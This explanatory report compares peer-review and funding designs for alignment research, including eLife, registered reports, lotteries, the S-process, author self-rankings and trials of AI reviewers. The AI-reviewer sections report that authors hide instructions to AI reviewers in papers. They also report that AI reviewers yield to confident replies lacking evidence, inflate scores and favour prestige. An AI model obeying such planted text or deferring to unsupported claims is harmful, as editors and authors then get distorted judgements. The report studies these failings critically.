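The life sciences journal *eLife* went further in January 2023, when it stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review. *The first year of a new era* (Behrens, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) describes the new process. Authors must first post a preprint. If an editor sends it to reviewers, *eLife* will publish it with their reviews, any reply from the authors and a short assessment by the editor and reviewers. The assessment rates the findings from "useful" to "landmark" and the evidence from "inadequate" to "exceptional". *eLife* still publishes a paper whose evidence is rated inadequate, and readers can see the rating.

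Reviewers therefore can't stop publication, but editors can. eLife reports more than 12,000 submissions and about 3,000 reviewed preprints in the first two years. Some papers were still under review by then, but editors must have turned away most of the rest. According to *How and why eLife selects papers for peer review*, editors consider whether they can find good reviewers and whether the reviews would be valuable to scientists. An alignment journal that used the first criterion might turn away the papers most at risk of premature rejection, because editors often can't find qualified reviewers for them.

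Papers that get past the editors appear with their reviews a median of 95 days after submission, faster than the 120 days ICLR planned for its 2026 decisions.

*eLife* lost its impact factor because of the new process. The Publication Plan's *eLife’s peer review approach leads to loss of impact factor* (2025) explains that Clarivate, the company that calculates impact factors, stopped providing them for journals that publish papers without reviewers' endorsement. *eLife* could have changed its process but accepted partial indexing in Clarivate's database instead.

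Behrens, Dalal and Harper (2026), in *Rethinking how research is reviewed and published*, say that authors, reviewers, editors and funders still support *eLife*, although journals that lose their impact factor, normally for misconduct, tend to lose their submissions and editorial boards. In an early update, *eLife* reported a substantial fall in submissions from China, where researchers depend heavily on impact factors, but broadly unchanged trends elsewhere. UKSG's *Over 100 institutions and funders confirm recognition of eLife papers* adds that the Chinese Academy of Sciences still ranks *eLife* as a top-tier journal. However, *eLife* gathered the institutions' statements itself, and institutions that had stopped recognising its papers had less reason to reply.

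These figures show that a well-known journal can survive the change, but not how many good papers *eLife* has published that it would previously have rejected. A new alignment journal would have no impact factor to lose, but it would lack the reputation *eLife* built over a decade, so its authors might have trouble persuading a university that publication meant much. Like The Unjournal, it would also have to find experts in time.

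### Reviewing the plan before the results

For a registered report, researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for changes to this plan. If the editors approve it, they promise to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan and the data pass agreed quality checks. The neuroscience journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013.

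Registered reports protect sound studies from being rejected for a null result, meaning the data didn't support the hypothesis. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The choice of topics may explain part of the difference, because many of the registered reports tried to replicate earlier findings, and researchers may prefer the format when they doubt a hypothesis.

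Reviewing the plan for the paper on detecting deception could also let the team fix problems before running the experiment, when changes take little work. A reviewer might notice, for example, that deceptive answers are likely to be longer than honest ones and ask the team to match their lengths. If the method failed, the journal would still publish the result, which could stop a company from relying on a similar method.

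Waiting for reviews delays the start of the work. If they take three months, a newer model may have replaced the one the team planned to test. The format also suits exploratory research poorly, because the researchers don't yet know which analysis they will need.

The Alignment Journal's founders consider registered reports a low priority because they expect mostly theoretical papers. A mathematician usually cannot promise to follow a fixed plan for proving a theorem. Riedel compared registering the Journal's numerical experiments to registering numerical work in mathematics. Registration would make more sense for an expensive training run, where a design flaw could waste most of a project's budget.

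### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and may choose some clear winners, and the funder draws lots among some or all of the rest. Funders have organised this in different ways:

- The Swiss National Science Foundation estimates each proposal's rank from reviewers' scores, along with the uncertainty in that rank. It can draw lots among proposals that it can't reliably place above or below the funding line.
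- The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began a trial in 2022 with small grants of up to £10,000. Reviewers decide only whether a proposal is good enough, and every proposal that passes enters the draw.
- The Volkswagen Foundation added a lottery in 2017 to Experiment!, a programme for risky ideas. A jury chose some projects, and the foundation drew others from those the jury considered good enough.

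Lotteries help most when reviewers have a consistent but mild bias. Suppose a funder has 20 grants for 100 proposals. Its reviewers pick ten clear winners, reject 60 proposals and leave 30 in the middle for the other ten grants. If the reviewers always rank unusual work near the bottom of that middle group, an unusual proposal will lose every time under an ordinary ranking. In a lottery it has a one-in-three chance each time, or about a 70% chance of winning at least once in three rounds (1 − (2/3)³). But if reviewers put the proposal among the 60 they reject, the lottery won't help.

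The British Academy has reported that its trial attracted and funded a more diverse group of researchers, including more from minority ethnic backgrounds and from institutions that had rarely won its grants. This comparison is with earlier years, when other conditions may also have been different, and it measures who received the money rather than what they discovered. The Volkswagen Foundation's programme allows a more direct test, because the jury and the lottery chose from the same proposals. But it funded so few projects that only a large difference in their success would be detectable, and risky research can take many years to produce results.

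A lottery still requires reviewers to read every proposal, so it saves expert time mainly by shortening arguments about borderline cases. No major alignment funder appears to choose proposals by lottery.

### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets a reviewer fund one proposal even if every other reviewer dislikes it. The best-known example is Villum Experiments, a Danish programme that the Villum Foundation launched in 2017 to fund unconventional research. Each reviewer has one ticket and doesn't know who wrote the proposals.

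This is a champion rule with a limit on how often each reviewer can use it. If 20 reviewers have one ticket each, their tickets can fund at most 20 proposals, so the funder knows the most it can lose on bad choices.

There is little evidence on whether projects funded by golden tickets succeed more often than others. The Villum programme also makes applications anonymous to address a different problem, the disadvantage unknown researchers face, so its overall results can't show how much either feature helps. Anonymity would also protect less against favouritism in a field as small as alignment.

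### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate champion rule, and much of its money goes to AI safety. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka devised the method, which they call the S-process because it relies on simulation. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is also the main funder. The process has six steps:

1. The funders choose a group of advisers, called recommenders. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, there are normally six.
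2. The recommenders read the applications and declare conflicts of interest. Someone with a conflict can answer questions about an applicant but can't direct money to it.
3. For each application, a recommender estimates how much good the first dollar would do, how much money the applicant could use before more became worthless, and how quickly the benefit falls in between.
4. The recommenders discuss their disagreements over several meetings and revise their estimates.
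5. The funders decide how much money each recommender will direct. In the simulation, the recommenders then take turns giving $1,000 to the application where they think it would do the most good, given what that application has already received.
6. The funders review the result and make the final decision.

A simplified example shows how this protects unusual work. Ana and Ben each have $100,000 to divide between a theory project that could use up to $200,000 and a benchmark that could use up to $400,000. Ana values the first dollar at 10 for the theory project and 5 for the benchmark. Ben values it at 0 for the theory project and 10 for the benchmark. The values of additional dollars fall linearly to zero as a project's funding reaches the most it could use.

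Ana spends all her money on the theory project, because even her last $1,000 does more good there by her estimate than it would do for the benchmark. Ben spends all of his on the benchmark. If the fund had averaged their estimates first, the theory project would have received much less:

| | Ana and Ben take turns | The fund averages their estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Theory project | $100,000 | about $29,000 |
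| Benchmark | $100,000 | about $171,000 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a main panel of six recommenders, two specialised panels of three, and a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's estimates. The simulated recommender accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended.

MIRI was recommended for $54,000 that year, all of it from one of the specialised panels. The main panel and the simulated recommender allocated it nothing. The simulated recommender had a small budget and many other applications to fund, so its zero doesn't mean the average recommender thought MIRI's work was worthless. The same specialised panel also recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, although two recommenders publicly disowned the grant.

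The method gives applicants a reason to ask for too much. Suppose the value of each extra dollar falls linearly, reaching zero at the amount the applicant can use, and recommenders stop funding the project once an extra dollar does half as much good as the first. An applicant who could use $100,000 would receive $50,000, but could get $100,000 by convincing the recommenders that it could use $200,000. Recommenders can adjust the shape of the curve to compensate, but only if they notice the problem.

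Recommenders who share the same assumptions may all overlook the same project. In at least one earlier round, Tallinn tried to prevent this by looking for recommenders with different views and choosing them partly at random. The process also takes a lot of experts' time. That round required four long meetings and many hours of reading and interviews.

The fund's records show which panel recommended each grant and what the simulated recommender would have given, so a researcher could test the method by comparing projects that one panel strongly supported with those that had wider support. The S-process is the champion rule that alignment funders have used most, but its effect on the quality of research will remain unknown until someone makes this comparison.

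### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Conferences can also ask authors which of their papers are best. Authors know their work well but have a reason to praise it, so the statistician Weijie Su proposed asking them only to rank their own submissions. His method, the isotonic mechanism, changes reviewers' scores only as much as needed to fit the author's ranking.

Suppose the average scores of an author's four papers are 8, 7, 4 and 3. The author agrees about the best and the worst but thinks the paper with a 4 is better than the one with a 7. The new scores *r* are the ones that minimise

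(8 − *r*₁)² + (7 − *r*₂)² + (4 − *r*₃)² + (3 − *r*₄)²

subject to the author's order, *r*₁ ≥ *r*₃ ≥ *r*₂ ≥ *r*₄. The solution gives both disputed papers 5.5 and leaves the other two unchanged.

In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on 2,592 submissions ranked by 1,342 authors. They took one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score using the authors' rankings, and checked how well the adjusted score predicted the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

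So an author's ranking helps to predict what other reviewers will think. It can therefore correct for one unusually harsh reviewer, but this test can't show whether it corrects a misunderstanding that most reviewers share. Citations provide some evidence on that question. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, followed 1,527 of the submissions for 16 months and compared each author's highest and lowest papers, first by the author's own ranking and then by the final review scores:

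| Papers | How they chose the highest and lowest | Average citations, highest | Average citations, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Accepted | Review scores | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected | Author's ranking | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Rejected | Review scores | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Only the differences based on authors' rankings were statistically significant. ICML rejected seven of the 22 papers that later received more than 150 citations, and four of those seven each had a first-place ranking from at least one author. The most cited paper also had a first-place ranking from its authors, although reviewers scored it lower than their other submissions.

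This is good evidence that authors know something reviewers miss, but it probably overstates how much. Authors may promote their favourite papers more, which would itself attract citations. Su and colleagues checked that early preprints and self-citations didn't explain the result, but authors can promote papers in other ways. Su and colleagues also lost track of papers whose titles or author lists had changed, which may happen more often after a rejection.

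Authors gave these rankings knowing that they wouldn't affect any decision. Only 59% said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted. Suppose a conference accepts papers with an adjusted score of at least 6, and an author has one paper with an 8 and another with a 5. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, so only the stronger paper gets in. If the author ranks the weaker paper first, both get 6.5 and both get in. Su proved that ranking honestly is an author's best strategy under certain conditions, but those conditions don't cover an author who wants as many acceptances as possible. A professor might also rank a paper higher because its student author is about to look for a job.

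ICML 2026 was the first conference to let authors' self-rankings affect its review process. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the conference used the rankings only to direct area chairs' attention. If the adjusted score differed greatly from the reviewers' score, the area chair saw a flag and could re-examine the reviews or recruit another reviewer. The flag didn't show whether the author thought the paper was better or worse than the reviewers did.

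Hiding the direction of the score change limits the damage from dishonest rankings, but much of the extra attention then goes to papers that weren't wrongly rejected. In the example with four papers, both disputed papers move by 1.5 points, so both would get the same flag, even though the author thinks reviewers overrated one of them.

ICML calculated a separate score from each co-author's ranking and averaged the scores, because this had reduced errors the most in the 2023 data. But as Su and colleagues had pointed out, simple averaging doesn't generally preserve the guarantee that authors do best by ranking honestly.

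The method does nothing for someone who submits a single paper, unless a co-author has submitted others. In 2023 only 24% of authors had more than one submission, though 77% of papers had at least one such author. An independent alignment researcher with one unusual paper could easily get no help from it. Authors with many papers benefit most, but splitting their lists by topic reduces this advantage. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rejoinder* that the error still fell by about 21% overall when lists were split this way.

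The researchers say ICML 2026 included a randomised experiment on how the length of an author's ranking affects the outcome, and they expect to report the findings later in 2026. The published studies don't give separate results for alignment papers.

### Ratings, rewards and penalties for reviewers

Some false rejections happen because a reviewer hardly read the paper. Authors are well placed to notice this, but they also tend to dislike reviewers who criticise them. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) cites a NeurIPS study from 2022 in which authors were more likely to call a review helpful if it recommended acceptance. People also gave higher ratings to reviews that were longer but contained no more information.

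Kim and colleagues propose releasing each review in two parts. Authors first see the reviewer's summary, list of strengths and clarifying questions, and rate how well the reviewer understood the paper. They see the criticisms and scores only after submitting this rating, so they can't use it to retaliate. The area chair receives the rating along with the reviewer's average across several papers.

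A reviewer who misunderstands a paper's purpose will often reveal this in the summary, so the method could catch some premature rejections. But it wouldn't catch a reviewer who summarises a conceptual argument accurately and then rejects it because it has no experiment. Reviewers might also fill the first part of the review with praise to get a good rating. Kim and colleagues suggest limiting its length and testing the method at a workshop or small conference track, but the method remains a proposal.

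They would also reward the best-rated reviewers with digital badges for their academic profiles, and score reviewers on the later influence of papers they had reviewed. As described, the score would credit reviewers even for influential papers they tried to reject. To discourage false rejections, it would have to account for what each reviewer recommended.

Rewards that cost money are hard to sustain. ICML planned to compensate the top 10% of its reviewers in 2024 but had to compensate fewer because it lacked funds. The Alignment Journal can consider much larger payments because it expects far fewer papers.

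Other conferences punish careless reviewers. The computer vision conference CVPR desk-rejected 19 papers in 2025 because their authors had been highly irresponsible reviewers, and ICML warned in 2026 that it might desk-reject all the papers of a reviewer or area chair who neglected their duties. Such threats may improve reviews. But rejecting a sound paper as punishment is also a false rejection, and the reviewer's co-authors may have done nothing wrong.

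### Appeals and readers' interest

An appeal lets an author point out a specific mistake, such as a reviewer demanding a comparison already in the paper. Reviewers do extra work only when someone appeals. Appeals should probably go to someone who wasn't involved in the original decision, since area chairs in the NeurIPS experiment rarely concluded that the other committee had been right. The Alignment Journal's full board will hear appeals, which provides some independence, but the Journal is too new to have published any results.

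Even an independent board can't easily correct a premature rejection. It can check whether a reviewer misread a theorem, but it may have no better way than the reviewers did of judging whether a new framework deserves attention.

A conference could also consider how many people want to read a paper. Reviewers at machine learning conferences often bid for the papers they want to review, so organisers already have some of this information. A paper with many bids might deserve acceptance even if it is still immature. This would address rejections by reviewers who don't see why a topic matters to anyone.

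The raw number of reviewer bids would be a poor criterion for accepting alignment papers. If only 20 of a conference's reviewers know a speciality, a paper on it might get at most 20 bids, while an ordinary paper on a fashionable topic gets hundreds. TMLR and the Alignment Journal avoid this problem because a paper needs to appeal to only some of their readers. Bids also reflect titles and abstracts more than the work itself. Conferences have not yet tested bids as a criterion for acceptance.

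### The designs compared

Registered reports and authors' rankings have the best evidence, but the studies of registered reports are mostly from psychology, and authors' rankings mainly help people with several submissions. Designs that need no additional reviewers are the easiest to adopt for alignment research. The last two columns give a judgement of how well each design would work with few reviewers and show whether anyone has used it for alignment research.

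| Design | Error it targets | Strength of the evidence | Fit to a field with few reviewers | Use in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging soundness only | Rejection for lack of importance | Weak and indirect | Good for experiments and proofs | Yes, at TMLR |
| Reviews without a decision | Rejection after review | Good on *eLife*'s survival, weak on quality | Fair, because editors still need experts | Considered by The Unjournal |
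| Registered reports | Rejection of null results | Moderate, from psychology | Fair for planned experiments, poor for theory | Only proposed |
| Partial lottery | Mild bias near the funding line | Some on who wins, little on results | Good, but reviewers must still read everything | No known use for choosing proposals |
| Golden tickets | One supporter outvoted by the rest | Weak | Good if reviewers differ, but open to favouritism | No known use in this form |
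| S-process | One supporter outvoted by the rest | Weak, with no comparison of results | Good if recommenders differ, but takes much of their time | Yes, for grants |
| Authors' rankings | Unusually harsh or careless reviews | Moderate, with the 2026 trial's results still to come | Good for authors with several papers | Only as part of ICML |
| Authors' ratings of reviews | Reviewers who misread the paper | Weak | Fair, but may put reviewers off | Only proposed |
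| Rewards and penalties for reviewers | Careless reviews | Weak | Rewards fair, penalties risky | Payments at ODYSSEY and planned by the Alignment Journal |
| Appeals | Clear factual mistakes | Weak | Good if someone independent is available | Offered by the Alignment Journal |
| Readers' interest | Reviewers who don't see why a topic matters | None from trials of bids | Poor if it favours popular topics | As a minimum standard at TMLR and the Alignment Journal |

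## Whether AI reviewers help or harm

Even a lottery needs people to read the submissions, and AI tools now help authors write papers faster than experts can read them. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took about eight years to double, then about two years to double again. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI.

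Experts couldn't review all of these papers properly. With three reviews per paper and ten hours per review, reviewing that September's submissions would take about 1.2 million hours, or a month of full-time work for more than 7,500 people. Alignment research could face the same problem, because the supply of papers no longer depends on the number of researchers. The journal *Mirror* already publishes interpretability research that language models conduct and write up.

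### New limits on submissions

In 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review. Since January 2026, first-time authors in every field have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Previously, an email address from a reputable institution was enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026). In October 2026, arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month, which Boboris describes as a stopgap.

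arXiv also suspends authors for a year if a paper clearly shows that they didn't check a language model's output. The examples in CERN Courier (2026) include citations to nonexistent papers and leftover notes from the model, such as a reminder to fill in the real experimental numbers. After the suspension, arXiv accepts some authors' work only if it has passed peer review, typically until they have submitted three such papers. Research integrity specialists welcomed the penalty, but Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports their doubts that arXiv can enforce it on such a large scale.

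Software that looks for invented references makes mistakes. The software ICLR used in 2026 flagged real papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated into English. At least three people therefore checked each flagged submission before ICLR rejected it. arXiv would struggle to do the same, since it receives about twice as many papers in a month as ICLR did in that whole round.

LessWrong bars first-time writers from using any AI-written text, according to *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*. Established users may get help from AI, but they must vouch for everything in the post and should spend at least a minute on every 50 words. An update, *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy*, introduced marked blocks for passages that an AI wrote or heavily edited. Light editing and transcription of the author's dictation don't need a block. One moderator explains that readers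 should be able to treat a post as the author's testimony, so that if the author says a result surprised them, it actually did.

### Whom the rules exclude

Much alignment research consists of conceptual arguments, and many of the people who write them have no academic post. An independent researcher might write an argument about how a future AI system could hide its goals. If arXiv's moderators classify it as a position paper, it must pass peer review before she can post it in the computer science section. But the Alignment Journal only considers papers that have been posted as preprints, so to submit there she would have to use another archive the journal accepts.

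Authors at a university may find it easier to use their institution's repository. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, invites Stanford authors to post papers that arXiv now turns away and gives each one a permanent identifier for citations.

Taken literally, LessWrong's rule for first posts would also exclude the researcher's essay if she wrote it in Portuguese and had an AI translate it. One commenter on the policy, who had scored over 90 on the TOEFL English test, said non-native speakers find it very hard to write as clearly as the site expects without sounding like an AI.

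LessWrong's moderators have a good reason to be strict. One of them said in 2025 that the site was getting four or five AI-written posts a day and that these were clearly much worse than the others. That is about 1,600 a year. If 1% contained a valuable idea and each post took half an hour to assess, moderators would need about 800 hours a year to find 16 of them, or 50 hours for each. The rule does less harm if those authors can rewrite their posts in their own words, but some will give up.

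The monthly limit and the penalty for invented references are the least likely to exclude unusual ideas, because nobody has to judge whether an idea is good. The rule on position papers is more worrying. When a conference wrongly rejects an experimental paper, people can still read it on arXiv, but reviewers who misunderstand a conceptual paper may now keep it off arXiv too. Nobody seems to have counted how many sound papers these rules have excluded.

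### Feedback on reviewers' drafts

Reviewers have also turned to AI to save time. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that a detector classed 21% of all 75,800 reviews of papers at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. ICLR ran two detectors of its own and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged, but left the chairs to judge whether those reviews were poor.

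Banning AI can also lead to false rejections. ICML 2026 assigned some papers to reviewers who had agreed not to use language models, then used watermarked copies of the papers to catch some who did. It flagged about 1% of all reviews and desk-rejected 497 papers as a result, though those papers may have been sound.

ICLR tried something more constructive in 2025. An AI tool read more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews and looked for vague comments, rude language and objections that the paper had already answered. It sent private suggestions to the reviewers, who could ignore them, before the authors saw anything. The Alignment Journal, which surveys such trials in a post about its plans for AI, gives these results:

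- 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and they adopted more than 12,000 suggestions in total.
- People who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review 89% of the time.
- Reviewers in the feedback group wrote longer and more substantial comments in the later discussion with authors.

ICLR chose the reviews at random, so the tool probably caused the difference in discussion. The 89% figure covers only reviewers who chose to make changes, and these results don't show whether ICLR made better decisions. Still, the design carries little risk of premature rejection, since the AI never judges the paper. The AI may prevent some rejections by pointing a careless reviewer to a passage they missed.

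### AI reviews at AAAI-26

For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers under full review one AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews were clearly labeled and included no scores or recommendations to accept or reject. They took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 per paper.

The organisers then asked authors, reviewers and chairs to compare the AI and human reviews, and received 5,834 responses. The table shows the average difference on a scale from −2 to +2, where a positive number means respondents favoured the AI.

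| Quality of the review | AI compared with human |
|---|---|
| Finding technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points nobody had considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting better presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting better research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Keeping minor issues in proportion | −0.38 |

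Survey respondents were impressed by the errors the AI found, but they also thought it made more errors of its own. Among reviewers, 46.6% said it caught problems that people would struggle to find, 49.4% said it missed problems that people would catch, and only 13.8% said it changed their assessment of the paper. Those who answered may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't, and authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers and chairs. Every paper received an AI review, so AAAI had no comparison group to show whether the reviews improved its decisions.

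The organisers also planted errors in 120 papers that AAAI had accepted the year before, producing 783 altered versions. The full AAAI system, which reviews a paper in several stages, found about 21 more of every 100 planted errors than a language model given a single prompt. So the way a conference sets up its AI reviewer can greatly affect how many errors it finds.

### The study with 45 scientists

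*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reviewers' criticisms are right, which opinion surveys can't establish. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours checking 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. They first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they judged whether it mattered, and if it mattered at least a little, whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

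OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of all three, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were about issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

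The AI had to beat the best of up to three people, which made the comparison demanding, but other conditions favoured the AI. Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms and to support them with quotations, whereas the human reviewers had written ordinary reports with an average of 8.8 criticisms. If the scores represent the share of criticisms that are good, then at the average length for each group, a GPT-5.2 review would contain about 2.5 good criticisms and the best human's review about 4.2, so an editor who wants to find every serious problem might still prefer the human.

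The scientists also noticed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews that weren't in the human ones. Three of them led to most of the incorrect criticisms: poor knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of long papers and their supplements, and exaggerating minor problems. The first is a particular concern for alignment, whose subfields have few written conventions for a model to learn. The study covered only papers from the physical, biological and health sciences that were eventually published, so it can't show how AI would review an alignment paper or how well it would distinguish good papers from bad ones. Stronger models have also appeared since the study.

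Some evidence comes from real editorial decisions at *NEJM AI*, a medical journal about AI, which had two language models review clinical trials that its editors already expected to accept. The models found implausible sample sizes and incomplete descriptions of how patients were randomised, which some human reviewers had missed. An editor can confirm errors like these by looking at the paper.

### Too much agreement

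Baumann and colleagues argue that AI shouldn't write reviews yet. They say any automated system must preserve the variety of opinions among reviewers and prevent authors from raising their scores without improving the science, and that current systems do neither. They add that meeting both conditions wouldn't be enough, because conferences would still have to decide who is accountable for mistakes.

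To test the first condition, they converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then measured how similar the lists were. A score of 1 would mean that two reviews pointed in exactly the same direction. They also had AI reviewers assess 60 papers from ICLR 2026:

| Comparison | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Different reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
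| Reviews of different papers, GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 |
| Reviews of different papers, Claude | 0.470 | 0.553 |

Part of this similarity is style, but AI reviewers also share more criticisms than human reviewers do. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of the papers, while even the most common phrases in ICLR's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. For reviews of the same paper, the gap in similarity between AI and human reviewers grew when Baumann and colleagues looked only at the weaknesses and questions. Kim and colleagues compared the criticisms themselves and found an overlap of 21.0% between AI reviewers, against 3.1% between human ones.

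Agreement is harmful when reviewers share the same mistakes. In the earlier example of a venue with an acceptance threshold of 5, four reviewers with independent mistakes rejected 16% of good papers. If *n* reviewers' mistakes instead have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average score is

4 × [1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *ρ*]

Here, a single reviewer's score has a variance of 4. With a correlation of 0.5, four reviewers would reject 26% of good papers, and an unlimited number would still reject 24%.

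In experiments by Baumann and colleagues, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Good reviewers should agree about real differences in quality, so the 0.49 doesn't directly measure shared mistakes. The 0.15 is low partly because human reviewers disagree with each other.

Baumann and colleagues also checked whether human or AI scores better predicted ICLR's decisions. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This is weak evidence that people judge papers better than AI does, because area chairs rely on reviewers' opinions to make those decisions and may have discounted reviews that looked AI-written.

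The evidence against using a panel of AI reviewers is much stronger than the evidence against using one alongside several people. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's points, about the same share as another human did (25.8%).

### Gaming and inflated scores

On the second condition, Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers scored papers 0.45 points higher on average after a language model had reworded them, although the research was the same. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Conferences forbid this, but they generally let authors use AI to improve their writing. An author with a weak paper could therefore get a higher score without breaking any rules.

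Clearer writing can deserve a somewhat higher score, especially if the author isn't a native speaker. But if authors routinely reword their papers to satisfy AI reviewers, those who don't will be at a disadvantage. The reworded papers also became more alike, which could make an unusual paper harder to recognise.

AI reviewers in the experiments also scored papers more generously than people did. GPT gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude gave 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. A venue that applied its usual minimum score to the AI reviews would accept many more bad papers. If it accepted only the highest-ranked papers, the general inflation wouldn't matter, but a good paper that the AI ranked too low would be rejected.

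### Whether AI reviewers mark down unusual work

There is still little direct evidence on how AI reviewers treat unusual ideas. The most frequent complaint in the free-text comments on the AAAI trial was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly, which could lead it to dismiss an original idea or praise an ordinary one.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, tested related biases by changing how papers submitted to ICLR 2025 were presented and checking whether two AI reviewers changed their scores. The reviewers favoured prestigious institutions over unknown ones and gave lower scores to cautious writing. They were also swayed by confident author replies that offered no evidence.

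A venue can reduce the bias towards prestige by removing names before the AI reads the paper. The penalty for caution is harder to remove and especially bad for alignment research. Authors who study current models should admit that their results may not apply to future ones, but an AI reviewer could reward them for leaving that out. Semmelweis's critics dismissed his work partly because he claimed too much. Claiming less would have helped him with those critics, but it could hurt an author whose reviewer is an AI.

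A direct test would compare how often AI and human reviewers reject unconventional papers that specialists have since found to be correct and useful, and how often they reject a matched set of ordinary papers. The papers would have to be written after the models were trained, because a model trained on text about Shechtman's Nobel Prize won't reject a paper reporting the discovery of quasicrystals.

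### What the Alignment Journal plans

The Alignment Journal's founders don't want to ban AI. They expect alignment researchers to use it anyway, and plan to provide tools that authors and reviewers couldn't easily set up for themselves.

Finding reviewers is probably the safest use of AI in peer review, because an editor can ignore an unsuitable suggestion. Existing software tends to match papers with people through citations, so it can miss the link between two groups that study the same problem in different terms and never cite each other. A language model might detect that link. This could have helped Open Philanthropy, which found only one outside reviewer for MIRI's paper on self-replacing programs.

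**Screening** carries more risk. The founders want AI to find serious errors that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. At first only the editor would see the results. If the system proved accurate, it could later return flagged papers to their authors before an editor read them. Authors could address any valid criticism and resubmit, so a mistaken flag would delay a good paper but not necessarily keep it out.

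The founders count ignoring a standard counterargument as an error that editors can check. That is reasonable in an established subject, but in a new line of alignment research people may disagree about which counterarguments are standard. For conceptual papers, the Journal should treat flags about missing counterarguments as advice to the editor.

AI reports would come from specialised services at about $30 each, a small part of the roughly $3,000 the founders are willing to spend on reviewing a paper. Reviewers would see the AI report only after filing their own, so it couldn't influence their first impression, but they might then have to return to the paper to consider a problem they had missed. This would keep most of the variety that Baumann and colleagues want to protect.

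The founders are also interested in giving reviewers private AI feedback on their drafts, as ICLR did. Because the Journal expects few papers, an editor could check the AI's suggestions before reviewers saw them.

A more ambitious proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu would have authors and reviewers try to persuade an AI arbitrator instead of each other. They argue that judging a dispute after hearing both sides is easier than reviewing a paper from scratch, and support this with experiments on one paper that ICLR had rejected. The founders think it could work better for factual disputes than for arguments about a paper's importance. But an AI that gives in to confident replies that offer no evidence would make a poor arbitrator, so the Journal should test it on disputes with known answers before letting it influence a decision.
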